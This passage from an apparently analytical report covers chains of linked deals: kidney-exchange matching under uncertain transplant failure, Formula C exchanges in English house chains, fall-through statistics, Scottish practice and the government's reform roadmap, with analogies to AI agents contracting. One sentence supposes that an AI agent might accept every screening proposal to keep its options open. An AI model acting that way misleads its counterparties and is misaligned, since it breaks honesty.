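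Dickerson and colleagues then gave the software the wrong failure rate. When the true rate was 70%, any assumed rate from 40% to 90% gave the same gain of 0.14 transplants per pool over the usual method. An assumed rate of 10% to 30% gave a gain of only 0.01. The change comes at an assumed rate of one-third, above which two-way cycles are expected to produce more transplants than three-way ones. Overestimating the failure rate can do more harm than underestimating it. When no transplant would have failed, assuming a rate of 40% or more reduced the total by over one transplant per pool. These tests used one rate for all transplants, so they don't show what happens when the software rates an unreliable match as reliable.

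In a simulation of 24 weeks, with pairs joining and leaving each week, failure-aware matching produced roughly twice as many transplants as the usual method. This simulation again used the mixed rates and drew its patients from a model of the general population. When Dickerson and colleagues used patients from the federal programme and failure rates from the Alliance for Paired Donation, the median gain was between 0% and 7%, depending on the size of the pool. The Alliance's failure rates were lower than the mixed rates, and they were highest for patients whose antibodies would attack most donors' kidneys. These hard-to-match patients received 15% to 40% fewer transplants under failure-aware matching than under the usual method.

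The software had avoided hard-to-match patients because their matches were risky. When Dickerson and colleagues tripled the weight given to transplants for these patients, they received 1% to 19% more transplants than under the usual method. The total number of transplants changed by between −1% and +4%. The method's benefit therefore depends heavily on how much failure rates vary and which patients have high rates.

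A simpler precaution is to limit the length of chains. *Optimizing Kidney Exchange with Transplant Chains* (Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm, 2012) simulated 24 months of exchanges with software that ignored failure when it chose matches. Limiting chains to four transplants gave better results than limiting them to three or five. Longer chains reached more hard-to-match patients but were more likely to fail, and non-directed donors left if they had to wait too long.

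### Planning for a set number of failures

Programmes rarely know how likely each transplant is to fail. *Scalable Robust Kidney Exchange* (McElfresh, Bidkhori and Dickerson, 2018) instead uses robust optimisation. Planners set the maximum number of failures they want to guard against, and the software looks for the plan that does best if that many transplants fail in the most damaging places.

In one example, a pool allows either a chain of five transplants or two separate two-way cycles. If one transplant fails, the cycles still yield two transplants, while the chain yields none in the worst case, when the first step fails. The robust method therefore chooses the cycles, even though they plan only four transplants. If each transplant succeeds with probability p = 0.7, the expected number of transplants is 1.94 for the chain and 1.96 for the cycles, so the added protection doesn't lower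 the average yield.

The measured benefits were small. McElfresh and colleagues used federal pools from 2010 to 2016 and made between one and five transplants fail in each plan, with 400 trials for each number. The robust plans typically scored about 1% higher on average than the usual ones, and the standard deviation of their results was 1% to 2% lower. The worst trial almost always left no transplants under either method. The tests also gave the software the exact number of transplants that would fail, which no real planner knows.

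Bidkhori and colleagues argue that planning for the worst case is often too cautious, and illustrate this with a small pool. One swap consists of two transplants worth 10 points each, but each fails 60% of the time, so the swap is worth 3.2 points on average. Another has transplants worth 3 and 4 points that each fail 10% of the time, for an average of 5.7. The pool also has chains that begin with a transplant that is certain to go ahead but worth only 1 point. The usual method picks the first swap, the expected-value method picks the second, and the robust method picks one of the chains. Bidkhori and colleagues propose a compromise that gives weight both to the average result and to the average of the worst results, such as the worst tenth.

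Planners can also prepare for failures by choosing exchanges that are easy to repair. According to Barkel and colleagues, the British programme favours three-way cycles that contain a possible two-way swap. If the full cycle fails, the swap may still go ahead. At p = 0.7, one such fallback raises the cycle's expected number of transplants from 1.03 to 1.53, about the same as a three-step chain. This assumes the programme discovers the failure before any surgery begins.

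*Cutting Plane Approaches for the Robust Kidney Exchange Problem* (2021) combines repair with worst-case planning. The software chooses a plan, finds the withdrawals that would do the most damage after the best available repair, and looks for a plan that holds up better. The reported improvement is in computing speed and doesn't measure how many more patients would receive a kidney.

### Testing matches before committing

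Programmes can also reduce uncertainty by testing more matches before they choose a plan. They usually order crossmatches only for pairs they have already matched, so if a test fails, the patient's other possible donors are still untested and the exchange often collapses.

Blum, Dickerson and colleagues (2014), in *Ignorance is Almost Bliss*, propose testing several alternatives for each pair. The software finds the best plan and lists its matches for testing. It then finds the best plan that uses none of the cycles or chains already listed, adds that plan's matches to the list, and repeats this for a few rounds. Laboratories run all the tests at once, and the software uses the results to choose the final plan.

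Blum and colleagues compared the outcome with that of an ideal planner who knows in advance which matches would work. In simulated pools of 250 pairs with a 50% failure rate and only two-way cycles, a plan without advance tests achieved 29.8% of the ideal. One round of tests raised this to 50.6% and five rounds to 84.0%. When the simulation also allowed three-way cycles, five rounds raised the share from 22.2% to 69.3%. In 169 real federal pools, five rounds achieved over 90% of the ideal with two-way cycles and over 75% when the researchers added chains.

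Blum and colleagues also prove that for two-way cycles, the number of tests per pair needed to get close to the ideal does not grow with the size of the pool. Their method assumes a match that passes the test will go ahead, but real matches can still fail because of illness or a change of mind. They point out that tests cost money, that patients can give only a limited amount of blood, and that crossmatch results become less accurate with time.

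McElfresh, Sandholm and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Policy-Constrained Kidney Exchange via Pre-Screening*, allow for failures after a successful test. They assume that the programme can't change its matching software, since law or policy often fixes the rules. The programme can only ask a few hospitals in advance whether they would accept a particular donor. They used 324 federal pools from 2010 to 2019 and two sets of assumptions. In the first, hospitals reject half the matches they screen, every match they accept succeeds, and unscreened matches succeed half the time. In the second, hospitals reject about a third of the matches they screen, and whether an accepted match succeeds depends on how hard the patient is to match.

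Their simplest procedure repeatedly adds whichever question would most improve the expected result. Compared with no screening, it raised the median score by 64% under the first assumptions and 47% under the second. An earlier method that asked the same number of questions raised it by 45% and 12%, and random questions raised it by 10% and 0%. Under the second assumptions, the gain was 2% or less in a tenth of the pools and at least 344% in another tenth. McElfresh and colleagues report that around ten questions can more than double the quality of the final match.

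Additional information can make the result worse if the software still maximizes the number of planned transplants. Suppose it has chosen two separate two-way cycles, and each transplant has a 50% chance of success. A hospital then rejects a match in the first cycle. The software may now break up the second cycle to build a three-way cycle, because three planned transplants are more than two. But the three-way cycle yields only 0.38 transplants on average, while the two-way cycle it replaces would have yielded 0.50. Averaged over both of the hospital's possible answers, asking about the match lowers the expected number of transplants from 1.00 to 0.94.

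McElfresh and colleagues found that such losses were rare in the real pools. They also proved that when failures are independent and the software counts expected transplants, asking more questions never lowers the expected result. Testing and failure-aware matching therefore work best together.

### Applying the methods to contracts

A contract marketplace could use the same calculations if it knew every firm's offers and could choose which deals to combine. The bicycle order has no central planner, and each agent would choose the plan best for its own firm. Even kidney planners depend on what hospitals tell them. Dickerson and colleagues report that none of the pairs in the federal programme between October 2010 and May 2012 had a possible match within their own hospital, which suggests that hospitals kept the easy matches for themselves. Firms might likewise keep their reliable partners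 private and send the riskier deals to the marketplace.

The formula for a partly completed chain applies to few production contracts, because unfinished goods are worth little without another buyer. At p = 0.7, a planned chain of five transplants yields 1.94 transplants on average. The five-link bicycle order would be completed only 17% of the time. The six firms would gain a total of 60 if it succeeded and lose 12 if it failed, for an average gain of 0.1.

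Failure rates would be harder to estimate for AI agents than for kidneys, because a model update can change them overnight. The kidney formulas also assume that failures are independent. At p = 0.6, they favour a two-way cycle over a three-way one, with 0.72 expected transplants against 0.65. If one shared fault caused all the failures, each cycle would have a 60% chance of succeeding as a whole. The three-way cycle would then yield 1.8 on average and the two-way cycle 1.2, so software that assumed independence would pick the wrong one. Software that relied on past records might also keep rejecting new firms, as the kidney software did hard-to-match patients, and those firms would have no chance to build a record.

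Of these methods, testing before commitment seems to transfer best to contracts between AI agents. An agent could check a supplier's stock, spare capacity and credit, or ask whether the other agent has authority to sign. Many of these checks would be faster and cheaper than a crossmatch. But their results can go out of date. A frame builder with free machines at noon may sell that machine time by one o'clock unless it agrees to reserve it, as in the first phase of two-phase commit.

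Unlike patients and donors, firms can also bargain over price. If tests show that only one frame builder can complete the order, its agent can demand more money. The marketplace could reduce this problem by fixing prices before announcing the results. Bargaining can also help, since a firm with a poor record could offer a discount or deposit to offset the risk of including it. McElfresh and colleagues assume that hospitals answer screening questions honestly, but a firm's agent might accept every proposal to keep its options open.

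## What housing data show about collapsed chains

In England and Wales, a chain of house sales grows as separate households, each with its own solicitor, accept one another's offers. Nobody plans the whole chain, so it resembles the bicycle order more than a kidney exchange does. In a kidney exchange, the registry chooses every match.

Suppose Nina, a first-time buyer, agrees to buy Omar's flat. Omar needs the money from that sale to buy Priya's house, and Priya needs the money from hers to buy Quentin's cottage. Quentin is moving in with his daughter, so the chain ends with him. If Nina withdraws, Omar can't pay Priya and Priya can't pay Quentin. If Quentin withdraws, Priya has nowhere to go and may refuse to sell to Omar, who then has no reason to sell to Nina.

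Any of them can withdraw for months after an offer is accepted, because an accepted offer is not a contract. The Law Society's *Formulae for exchanging contracts by telephone*, guidance from the solicitors' professional body, cites a 1989 Act under which a contract for land must be in writing, include all the agreed terms and be signed by both sides. Solicitors usually prepare two identical copies, one for each side to sign, and the sale becomes binding when they exchange them. Until then, Omar can accept another buyer's higher offer, known as gazumping, and Nina can ask for a lower price after a survey. The *Home buying and selling reform roadmap* promises legislation for earlier binding contracts, but only after other reforms are in place.

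### Exchanging contracts along a chain

If Omar exchanged contracts with Priya before Nina had committed herself, he would have to buy a house with money he might never receive. Solicitors avoid this with a procedure called Formula C. In Nina's chain, the following steps would all happen on one day.

1. Nina's solicitor promises to exchange contracts whenever Omar's solicitor asks, up to an agreed time.
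2. Omar now has a guaranteed buyer for the day, so his solicitor makes the same promise to Priya's.
3. Priya's solicitor makes the same promise to Quentin's.
4. Quentin has no home to buy, so his solicitor can call Priya's and exchange at once.
5. Priya's solicitor calls Omar's, and Omar's calls Nina's. All three sales become binding almost simultaneously.

Nina cannot change her mind during the day, because she has authorised her solicitor to make an offer that she can't withdraw. The offer lapses if nobody calls by the agreed time. This is much like the prepared state in two-phase commit, except that each pair of solicitors makes its own arrangement and there is no central coordinator that could crash.

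As in Herlihy's swap, each promise should expire later than the one above it in the chain. If all the promises expired at 4 p.m. and Quentin's solicitor called at 3.59, Priya would have one minute to secure the sale of her house.

Solicitors can also begin with the purchase. In Oxford University Press's *Chapter 10 Residential transaction case study*, a solicitor gets the seller of the client's new home to release that contract for the day, exchanges contracts on the client's old home, and then calls back to exchange on the new one. Either way, the client in the middle has a guaranteed option on one contract before the other becomes binding.

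The system relies on trust between professionals. According to the Law Society, a solicitor who fails to keep one of these promises commits a serious breach of professional discipline, even if the failure was outside the solicitor's control. An AI agent has no licence to lose, so a similar procedure for agents would need escrow or some other guarantee.

Buyers normally pay a 10% deposit on exchange, and Formula C lets solicitors pass the money up the chain. The Law Society's *Code for signing and exchanging property contracts 2024* (2024), a draft meant to replace Formula C, would let Nina's solicitor keep her deposit and promise it to Omar's solicitor instead of sending it. Omar's solicitor could then promise it to Priya's, and so on. This would save several bank transfers but make three contracts depend on one sum of money.

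Formula C deals well with contracts that become binding in the wrong order, but solicitors can use it only when everyone in the chain is ready, and many chains fail before then.

### How many agreed sales fail

Estimates of how often agreed sales fall through range from about 24% to 35%. The government's figure of one in three appears to come from unpublished research by the consultancy TPXimpact, which MHCLG cites in a footnote. The estate agency Hamptons followed accepted offers for a year in *Later fall throughs* (2025). *Fixing the broken chain* (2025), from the mortgage lender Santander, includes an estimate for England and Wales by the consultancy WPI Economics.

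Firms that monitor the market report lower figures. Today's Conveyancer's *‘Modest but meaningful’ drop in fall-through rates across UK* (2026) gives quarterly rates for the whole United Kingdom from the data company TwentyCi. PropertyWire's *Agreed home sales fall 5.5% in a week* (2026) gives a weekly rate. Quick Move Now, a company that buys homes for cash, published *26% of Property Sales Fell Through Before Completion in 2025* (2026).

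| Origin of the figure | Failed sales | Rate | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHCLG | not given | about 33% | Transactions that fail |
| Hamptons | not given | 32.2% | Accepted offers that fail within a year |
| Santander | 530,000 a year | 35% | Failures as a share of failures plus the 970,000 sales in 2024 |
| Quick Move Now | not given | 26% | Sales that fell through in 2025 |
| TwentyCi | 67,489 in the first quarter of 2026 | 23.7% | Concluded listings with an agreed sale that failed to complete |
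| PropertyWire | about 4,700 in one week of November 2026 | 24.9% | Failures in a week compared with new sales agreed that week |

The 35% and the 4,700 are calculations from the published totals.

The weekly rate is the hardest to interpret, because most of the sales that fail in a given week were agreed in earlier weeks. It can rise even when fewer sales fail. In the week that PropertyWire describes, new sales fell from 20,100 to 19,000. Based on the rounded figures, failures probably also fell, from about 4,900 to 4,700, but the rate rose by around half a percentage point.

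Part of the gap between one in four and one in three may come from homes that lose a buyer and then find another. A count of accepted offers would include one failure in two for such a home, while a count of listings may include only a successful sale. Which?'s *Home buying and selling changes* quotes the chief executive of the property website Rightmove as saying that over one in five transactions "initially" falls through.

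TwentyCi's figures also include Scotland, where far fewer sales fail, but Scotland is too small to lower the British rate by more than about two percentage points. The totals still differ widely. *Property fall-throughs rise 6.6% in second quarter of 2026* (Loc, 2026) reports that TwentyCi counted 71,959 failures in that quarter, which suggests about 280,000 a year. Property Industry Eye's *Property sale fall throughs reach four year high* reports that View My Chain, a firm that tracks chains, counted 214,052 in the first eight months of 2025, a pace of about 320,000 a year. Santander's 530,000 is much higher than either, and the published definitions don't fully explain why.

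Hamptons' rate is the most useful for comparison with other kinds of chain because it is measured by following a defined group of accepted offers. It also shows how much failure depends on the property, since 40% of offers on flats failed within a year.

### When sales fail and what it costs

Around 38% of the failures that TwentyCi recorded in early 2026 happened within four weeks of the agreement, with slightly under 16% in the first two weeks and about 22% in the next two. After the twelfth week, each week accounted for less than 3% of failures.

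The risk of a sale failing in any one week falls from about 2.6% of all agreed sales in the third and fourth weeks to under 0.7% after twelve weeks. Property Industry Eye concludes that the risk drops sharply at that point, but failures in the many later weeks add up. Hamptons found that 19.3% of accepted offers failed within 90 days and 32.2% within a year, so about 40% of failures came after the first three months. Ten years earlier, the rates were 24.0% and 30.9%. Late failures have therefore nearly doubled, from 6.9% to 12.9% of accepted offers, even though early ones have become less common.

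People lose more money on surveys and legal work when a sale falls through late. Hamptons also found that sellers who lose a buyer late have become more likely to withdraw from the market than to try again, which makes the chain harder to repair.

In Santander's survey, only 17% of failures happened in the first month, a smaller share than in Hamptons' data. People may forget, or not think worth mentioning, a sale that collapsed before they had paid anyone. The two sources are closer on the share of failures within three months, which was about 57% in Santander's survey and 60% in Hamptons' data.

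Reported waiting times also depend on which stage they measure to. The government's 120 days run to completion, when the buyer gets the keys. Hamptons reports 113 days to the exchange of contracts, which comes before completion. Quick Move Now's *More Than 1 in 4 Uk Property Sales Collapse* (2026) gives 134 days to exchange, and Rightmove gives 170 days to complete a transaction. By any of these figures, a household usually spends more than three months in a deal that either side can abandon.

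Estimates of the cost per failure vary even more. MHCLG estimates around £800 for a seller. House Buyer Bureau, another company that buys homes, estimates £3,584 per failed sale, according to Loc. Santander gives an average of £1,240 for consumers and a national total of £560 million. These two figures are consistent only if £1,240 is the average among the roughly 85% of people who lost money, in which case the average across all failures would be about £1,060. Santander adds £950 million for lost work, lost leisure and distress, for a total of about £1.5 billion a year.

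None of these estimates separates the losses of the person who withdrew from those of everyone else. If Nina withdraws and loses £500, while Omar and Priya lose £2,000 each, an average does not show that the others bore most of the cost.

### First breaks and cascades

Quick Move Now attributes 13% of failed sales in 2025 to a break elsewhere in the chain. If that share held across the whole market, every 100 sales that failed for their own reasons would cause about 15 more to fail. In the federal kidney programme, each refusal was followed, on average, by slightly more than one other failed match.

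The 13% figure is uncertain, however. The company says in its notes that it buys and sells hundreds of properties a year, and the statistics seem to come from that business. For the first quarter of 2026, it attributed 37.5% of failures to surveys, 31.25% to buyers who changed their minds, 12.5% each to lending and chain breaks, and 6.25% to legal problems. These are all exact sixteenths, which suggests that the sample may have been only 16 failed sales, including two chain breaks. For 2025, the original release lists four causes that add up to 100%, but the version on Quick Move Now's *26% of property sales fell through before completion in 2025* web page has an extra row and adds up to 113%.

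*Almost half of home sellers hit by broken property chains* (Jones, 2026) reports a House Buyer Bureau survey that asked 1,072 sellers about their most recent sale. Just over half (52%) had been in a chain, and 45% of those had seen it break. The chain was later restored for 38% of those in a chain and broke down completely for 7%, so about five in six breaks were repaired.

Most sellers who completed after a break took at least four months to do so. Seven percent completed within a month, 29% in one to three months, 38% in four to six, 21% in seven to twelve, and 5% after more than a year. More than a third of those who experienced a break had their sale delayed, and about a quarter had to wait longer to buy their next home.

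The survey probably makes repair look easier than it is. It asked people about homes they had sold, so those who gave up after a collapse were less likely to take part. The 7% also represents only about 39 people. Even so, that figure fits poorly with the company's warning that one buyer's decision can "bring an entire chain crashing down".

These percentages measure different things and can all be true together. Suppose there are 100 chains of two sales each, and one sale breaks in 45 of them. In 38 of those, a new buyer or seller comes in and both sales complete. In the other seven, the second sale fails too. Counting the 38 replacements, 52 of 238 agreed sales fail, or 22%. Seven of the 52 failures, or 13%, are cascades, and everyone in 45% of the chains experiences a break. The example shows how frequent breaks and fairly rare cascades can occur in the same market, though its match with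 the published figures doesn't prove that real chains are this short.

Surveys of people's lifetime experience give even higher figures, though these do not measure the risk that a particular chain will collapse. *Half of buyers see property chains collapse* (Jones, 2025) reports that 54% of the buyers and sellers surveyed for the lender Together had at some point been in a chain that collapsed. Santander found that 23% of adults had at some point tried to buy a home and had the purchase fall through.

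### Buyers blame sellers and sellers blame buyers

The reported causes depend heavily on who answers. Santander's respondents were mostly describing failed purchases, and House Buyer Bureau's were all sellers.

| Reported cause | Quick Move Now, failed sales in 2025 | Jones, breaks that sellers saw | Santander, recent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer changed their mind | 36% | 60% | 12.5% |
| Mortgage or money problems | 33% | 8% | 10.5% no mortgage; 10.4% too little money |
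| Survey | 18% | 6% | 16.3% |
| Seller took a higher offer | not listed | 2% | 25.5% |
| Problem elsewhere in the chain | 13% | not applicable | 13.5% wider chain; 11.8% own buyer left |

Buyers name gazumping more often than any other reason, while sellers rarely mention it. Among Santander's respondents, 19.3% also said the process took so long that they had to find another property. Training software on only one side's records would distort its results about why deals fail. The same could happen if AI agents logged reasons only from their own principal's point of view.

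Santander's answers add up to 172%, so people could choose more than one. Between 13.5% and 25.3% therefore blamed a problem in the wider chain or the loss of their own buyer, depending on how many chose both. That would mean 16 to 34 further failures for every 100 with other causes. In addition, 14.2% said the seller had nowhere else to move, which could mean that the seller's own purchase failed or that the seller never found a home.

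Misattribution can make these estimates too high or too low. If Omar pulls out of buying Priya's house because Nina has withdrawn, Priya may report only that her buyer changed his mind. Her sale then looks like the first break in the chain, even though it failed in a cascade. Conversely, some sales counted as cascades would have failed anyway because of a bad survey or a jump in interest rates.

Commercial interests affect much of this evidence. Today's Conveyancer's *Half of sellers in property chains have been hit by buyers pulling out* describes House Buyer Bureau as a property purchase company, and the company gains business when sellers fear chains. Quick Move Now has the same interest, although it plays down chain breaks and blames individual buyers more. The company Together promotes bridging finance, short-term loans that let people buy a new home before selling the old one. Santander,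 as a mortgage lender, benefits when more sales are completed.

### Do longer chains fail more often?

No published figures appear to show failure rates by chain length. Even the length of a typical chain is uncertain. The property site WhatHouse says there are no official figures, and cites research by the estate agency Countrywide showing that the share of homes sold in a chain fell from 90% in 2005 to 67% in 2015. *Longer sales chains show uplift in housing market*, a 2013 account by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, mentions sales with three, four and five parties, but this was an impression rather than a count.

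Property Rescue's *“No Onward Chain” Meaning & Examples*, a page from another cash buyer, gives a 42% chance of failure with two houses and over 56% with three. These figures were probably calculated from the national failure rate rather than observed in chains of each length, because they almost exactly match the pⁿ formula with a 76% chance of success per sale (1 − 0.76² is 42%, and 1 − 0.76³ is 56%).

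The calculation treats every failed sale as a separate risk, but the national rate includes sales that failed in cascades, so the same break is counted more than once. The table shows the chance that a chain has at least one break if 24% of sales fail overall, under three assumptions about cascades. It assumes that first breaks are independent and that every chain has the same length.

| Sales in the chain | No failures are cascades | 13% of failures are cascades | Every break brings down the whole chain |
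|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 37% | 24% |
| 3 | 56% | 50% | 24% |
| 5 | 75% | 69% | 24% |

In the last column, all the sales in a chain succeed or fail together, so the share of chains that fail equals the share of sales that fail. Each sale in a five-sale chain would then have a 5.3% risk of breaking for its own reasons, which happens to be close to the 5% assumed for the bicycle order. With no cascades, the same records would imply a risk of 24% per sale. Estimating p from a national failure rate therefore requires separate information on how failures spread.

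House Buyer Bureau's 45% figure is inconclusive. A survey of sellers overrepresents long chains, because a chain of five sales has five sellers and a chain of two has only two. Sellers may also never learn of a distant break in their chain if someone repaired it. Households in long chains may differ from others too, for example because they have sold a home before and know what to expect.

A proper test would record every sale in a chain, the date of the first withdrawal and what happened to the other sales. The firms that track live chains may already hold such data. View My Chain's *Chain State Infrastructure* page shows chains advancing and collapsing across England and Wales, with failure rates by region. To predict how linked contracts fail, failure rates by chain length, with the first failure in each chain separated from later ones, would be more useful than another national average.

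### Why chains take time to build

A chain can complete only when it has a buyer with nothing to sell at one end and a seller with nothing to buy at the other. *Chain-Formation in the Owner-Occupied Housing Market* (Rosenthal, 1997) presents a computer model of how such chains slowly form. Buyers in the model accept only homes of the exact type and location they want.

In the model, existing owners search longer than first-time buyers or sellers of new homes because an owner has to find both a buyer and a suitable home. Rosenthal inferred that existing owners should lag behind the rest of the market, and British house prices clearly supported this.

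The delay matters because early agreements have to last until the later ones are made. Nina may have agreed to buy Omar's flat weeks before Priya finds Quentin's cottage. According to TwentyCi, about 9% of agreed sales fail in their first four weeks. Agents could search much faster than households, but they would have the same problem if firms in a chain had to hold their offers open while a neighbour with unusual requirements looked for a match.

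### Buying first or selling first

Owners can avoid being in the middle of a chain by selling and buying at different times. If Omar sells first, he has to rent for a while, and if he buys first, he has to pay for two homes. Either choice costs money but creates slack, because a failure on one side no longer stops the transaction on the other.

*Buying First or Selling First in Housing Markets* (Moen, Nenov and Sniekers, 2021) shows that these private choices can reinforce one another. The model assumes that owning two homes or none is worse than staying a little longer in a home that no longer suits. Owners therefore prefer to do the slower transaction first, to keep the gap between buying and selling short.

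Suppose buyers outnumber sellers, so that finding a home takes six months and selling one takes two. An owner who buys first spends six months in the old home and then owns two homes for two months. An owner who sells first spends two months in the old home and then rents for six. Both take eight months, but the costly period of owning two homes or renting lasts two months for the owner who buys first and six for the one who sells first.

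Each owner who buys before selling adds a buyer to the market without yet adding a home for sale. That makes homes even harder to find and gives the next owner a stronger reason to buy first. When sellers outnumber buyers, the opposite happens. Owners sell first, which adds more homes for sale and makes buyers scarcer. The same market can therefore settle into either pattern, even if the homes and the people are the same.

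Prices can weaken this feedback, but Moen and colleagues find that both patterns remain possible if prices don't react too strongly to the balance of buyers and sellers. Expectations about prices can also strengthen the feedback. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Moen, Nenov and Sniekers (2016) show that owners who expect prices to fall are more likely to sell first, which reduces the number of buyers relative to sellers and pushes prices down, as the owners expected.

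"Buying First or Selling First in Housing Markets" uses Danish property records to follow people who bought and sold homes in Copenhagen. The share who bought first rose from about 30% in 1994 to 80% in 2006, then dropped to about 40% by 2008 as the housing boom ended. Between 1993 and 2008, a rise of 10 percentage points in this share was associated with buying taking 14% longer and selling taking 10% less time. The paper's model predicts this pattern, but the correlation alone can't show whether owners' choices changed the market or responded to it.

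Moen and colleagues set their model to reproduce the change in the buy-first share between 2004 and 2008. In the model, a sudden switch from buying first to selling first accounted for nearly all of the change in how long homes took to sell, almost half of the change in the number of homes for sale, and about half of the change in the number of sales. Other causes, such as tighter credit, could have contributed to the rest and may also have triggered the switch.

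The model shows a different kind of coordination failure from the one in English chains, where most owners try to complete both transactions together. In the model, no contract breaks, but many sensible decisions push the market in the same direction. Supply agents face a similar choice between buying first and selling first. When frames are scarce, an assembler's agent has reason to secure them before it looks for a customer, and if many agents do this, frames become scarcer. Copenhagen's households took about two years to change their habits, but agents could all change theirs within a day.

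## Evidence on rules that make withdrawal costly

Withdrawing from an English house sale before the exchange of contracts usually carries no penalty. In the economic models, penalties discourage withdrawals that harm the rest of a chain. This prediction can be checked against experience in Scotland, where home sales follow different rules, and in the American government bond market, where traders began charging one another for late deliveries in 2009. The British government plans to make English sales binding earlier but has not yet decided who should pay when a chain collapses.

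### Scotland and England

Scottish solicitors form the contract for a house sale by exchanging letters called missives. Either side can withdraw until the solicitors conclude the missives, which traditionally happened much sooner than the English exchange of contracts. Hastings (2021), in *Property*, recalls a time when a binding contract soon followed an acceptable offer, and asks whether the long period of uncertainty that is now common is good for clients. Sellers also normally have to provide a survey and valuation before they market a home, so buyers learn about many defects before making an offer.

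Agreed sales fail far less often in Scotland than in England. ESPC's *Property sales more likely to be successful in Scotland than England* reports that between July and October 2023, 8.7% of homes listed with ESPC, a marketing service for Scottish solicitors, returned to the market after a sale fell through. The English rate for July to September was 27.3%. The two rates have different denominators, because the English one is a share of agreed sales and the Scottish one is a share of all listings, including homes that never found a buyer. If four-fifths of the listings had led to an agreed sale, the comparable Scottish rate would be about 11%, still less than half the English rate.

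In newer figures, property sales still fall through less often in Scotland than in England, although the Scottish rate has risen. ESPC's *Why 1 in 8 local property sales are falling through* gives a Scottish rate of 11.72% for 2026, compared with a ten-year average of 7.61%. It gives a rate of about 35% for England, and even the lowest English estimates are about twice the Scottish rate.

ESPC counts only sales that fail before the solicitors conclude the missives, when a Scottish buyer has no contract to break, so these figures can't show that penalties for breaking a contract work. Earlier commitment could still lower the rate by leaving less time to withdraw. In TwentyCi's data for the United Kingdom, about 9% of agreed sales fail within four weeks. If English sales became binding after four weeks and nobody changed their behaviour, the failure rate would therefore be close to Scotland's.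 But some people with doubts would probably withdraw sooner to beat the deadline.

Scotland also differs in ways that have little to do with contract law. Many Scottish solicitors act as estate agents, so they can find problems with a title or planning permission before a buyer appears. ESPC credits their codes of conduct with making gazumping rare. In *Freed from chains?*, Loudon (2019) says his firm of Scottish solicitors urges clients to sell before they buy. Clients who want to buy first can arrange a bridging loan or use a non-refundable deposit. These arrangements help keep households out of chains.

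ESPC names growing chains as the main cause of failed sales, which suggests that Scotland's low failure rate depended partly on having few chains. Loudon had warned in 2019 that English-style chains were appearing. He helped save one with six parties by emailing every solicitor and agent a full list of who was buying from whom. In another chain, five sets of clients were waiting for a law firm that had left the papers unread for three weeks. Loudon phoned the firm, and a week later every sale in the chain was binding. These are only two anecdotes, but they involved sharing information about the whole chain and pressing the slowest party, without a financial penalty.

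### Reservation agreements

English buyers and sellers can already choose to put money at risk before they exchange contracts. *Consultation Response*, by the Conveyancing Association, a trade body for about 75 conveyancing businesses, includes a model reservation agreement. Under it, buyer and seller each pay a deposit to the estate agent, and the seller stops marketing the home. They then have an agreed period, often four to six weeks, to exchange contracts. A party who cancels or isn't ready in time loses their deposit to the other, unless a listed exception applies.

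The exceptions can include a refused mortgage, a defective title, or repairs that would cost more than 1% of the price. Anyone who relies on an exception has to provide evidence, and a named expert settles disputes. The agreement is therefore a levelled commitment contract that allows withdrawal without penalty in some cases.

The government's *Home buying and selling reform roadmap* says that existing schemes for earlier commitment "have proven effective" but gives no failure rates for sales with and without them. The Conveyancing Association presents fewer failed sales as a potential benefit and advises the government to scrutinise any data on binding agreements before basing long-term decisions on it.

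Even a large difference in failure rates could be misleading, because people willing to risk a deposit are probably more committed to begin with. In a better test, randomly chosen estate agency branches would offer the agreement to all their clients. Researchers would then compare the failure rate for all sales at those branches, including sales without an agreement, with the rate at other branches.

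### The government's roadmap

The government published its plan on 19 June 2026. During 2026 it intends to promote reservation agreements and work out with the industry what information sellers could voluntarily provide in a "sales pack". In 2027 and 2028 it plans to work on the penalties for withdrawal. By the end of the current Parliament, it wants to pass a law requiring sellers to prepare a sales pack before listing a home. The pack would include property searches and a report on the home's condition.

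Binding conditional contracts would become compulsory only once sales packs were well established. MHCLG's *How we're making buying and selling a home simpler, faster* (2026) says that buyers and sellers could then withdraw only with "a valid reason", and that the changes will run until 2030. The government doesn't expect the reforms to apply in Scotland.

The size of the penalty is undecided. In the government's consultation, the most popular proposal was a percentage of the sale price or of the transaction costs, which 37% of respondents supported. The government also noted support for penalties that rise the later a sale fails, which makes sense because the other households have usually spent more by then.

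Quick Move Now attributed roughly 36% of its failed sales in 2025 to buyers who changed their minds and roughly 13% to breaks elsewhere in the chain. If penalties prevented every change of mind and a proportionate share of the chain breaks, about 41% of the failures would disappear, and the company's failure rate would drop from 26% to about 15%. The real effect would be smaller, because some buyers would pay the penalty and leave anyway, and others would find a valid reason to withdraw.

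Introducing sales packs first could help researchers separate the effect of better information from that of penalties. But Loc (2026), in *Conveyancers adopt property transaction reforms early*, reports that some firms are making changes up to three years before the government requires them. Comparing sales before and after the legal deadline would therefore understate the effect of those changes, because some earlier sales would already have benefited from them.

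A lower failure rate might also overstate the improvement. If buyers have to commit earlier, some who would have made an offer and later withdrawn will never make one. Fewer agreed sales would then fail, but no more people would move house. The number of completed sales and the money households lose on failed sales would be better measures of success.

### Conveyancers' objections

Conveyancers, the lawyers who handle property sales, supported earlier binding commitments by 45% to 38%, compared with 72% to 15% among all respondents to the consultation. Those opposed worried that people would be committed before legal checks, that those with good reasons to withdraw would be penalised, and that chains of linked sales would become more complicated.

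In response to the first concern, the government says nobody will have to sign a binding contract until sales packs are in place. To protect people with good reasons to withdraw, it promises a list of exceptions and a way to settle disputes. Respondents most often suggested exceptions for death or illness (30%), new information about the property (27%) and major financial changes (20%).

The Law Society's *Home buying and selling reforms*, which predates the roadmap, also argues that early binding contracts can work only if buyers have the necessary information first. In a survey of 210 Law Society members, more than two-thirds thought estate agents should not actively encourage preliminary contracts that depend on related sales and mortgages.

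The Conveyancing Association doesn't support binding offers under current conditions. Buyers would have to pay for legal and structural advice before they knew whether the seller would accept their offer, and could lose the home to someone who moved faster. A sales pack would reduce this problem, but buyers would still need someone to explain what the documents meant for them.

Better information alone may not make chains commit quickly either. According to the association, buyers of new homes who receive all the information on the first day can commit within 14 days, but the average rises to 48 days when they also have a home to sell.

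Disagreement has continued since the roadmap. *Property lawyers warn against rushed digital reforms* (Loc, 2026) reports that the Conveyancing Task Force objected to faster digitalisation without enough consultation. Law360's *Homebuying Reforms May Spark Disputes Over Exiting Deals* reports lawyers' warnings that there may be new disputes over when people can withdraw from a deal. The government has promised gradual change and accessible dispute resolution, but has not yet designed the dispute system.

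### Who pays when a chain collapses

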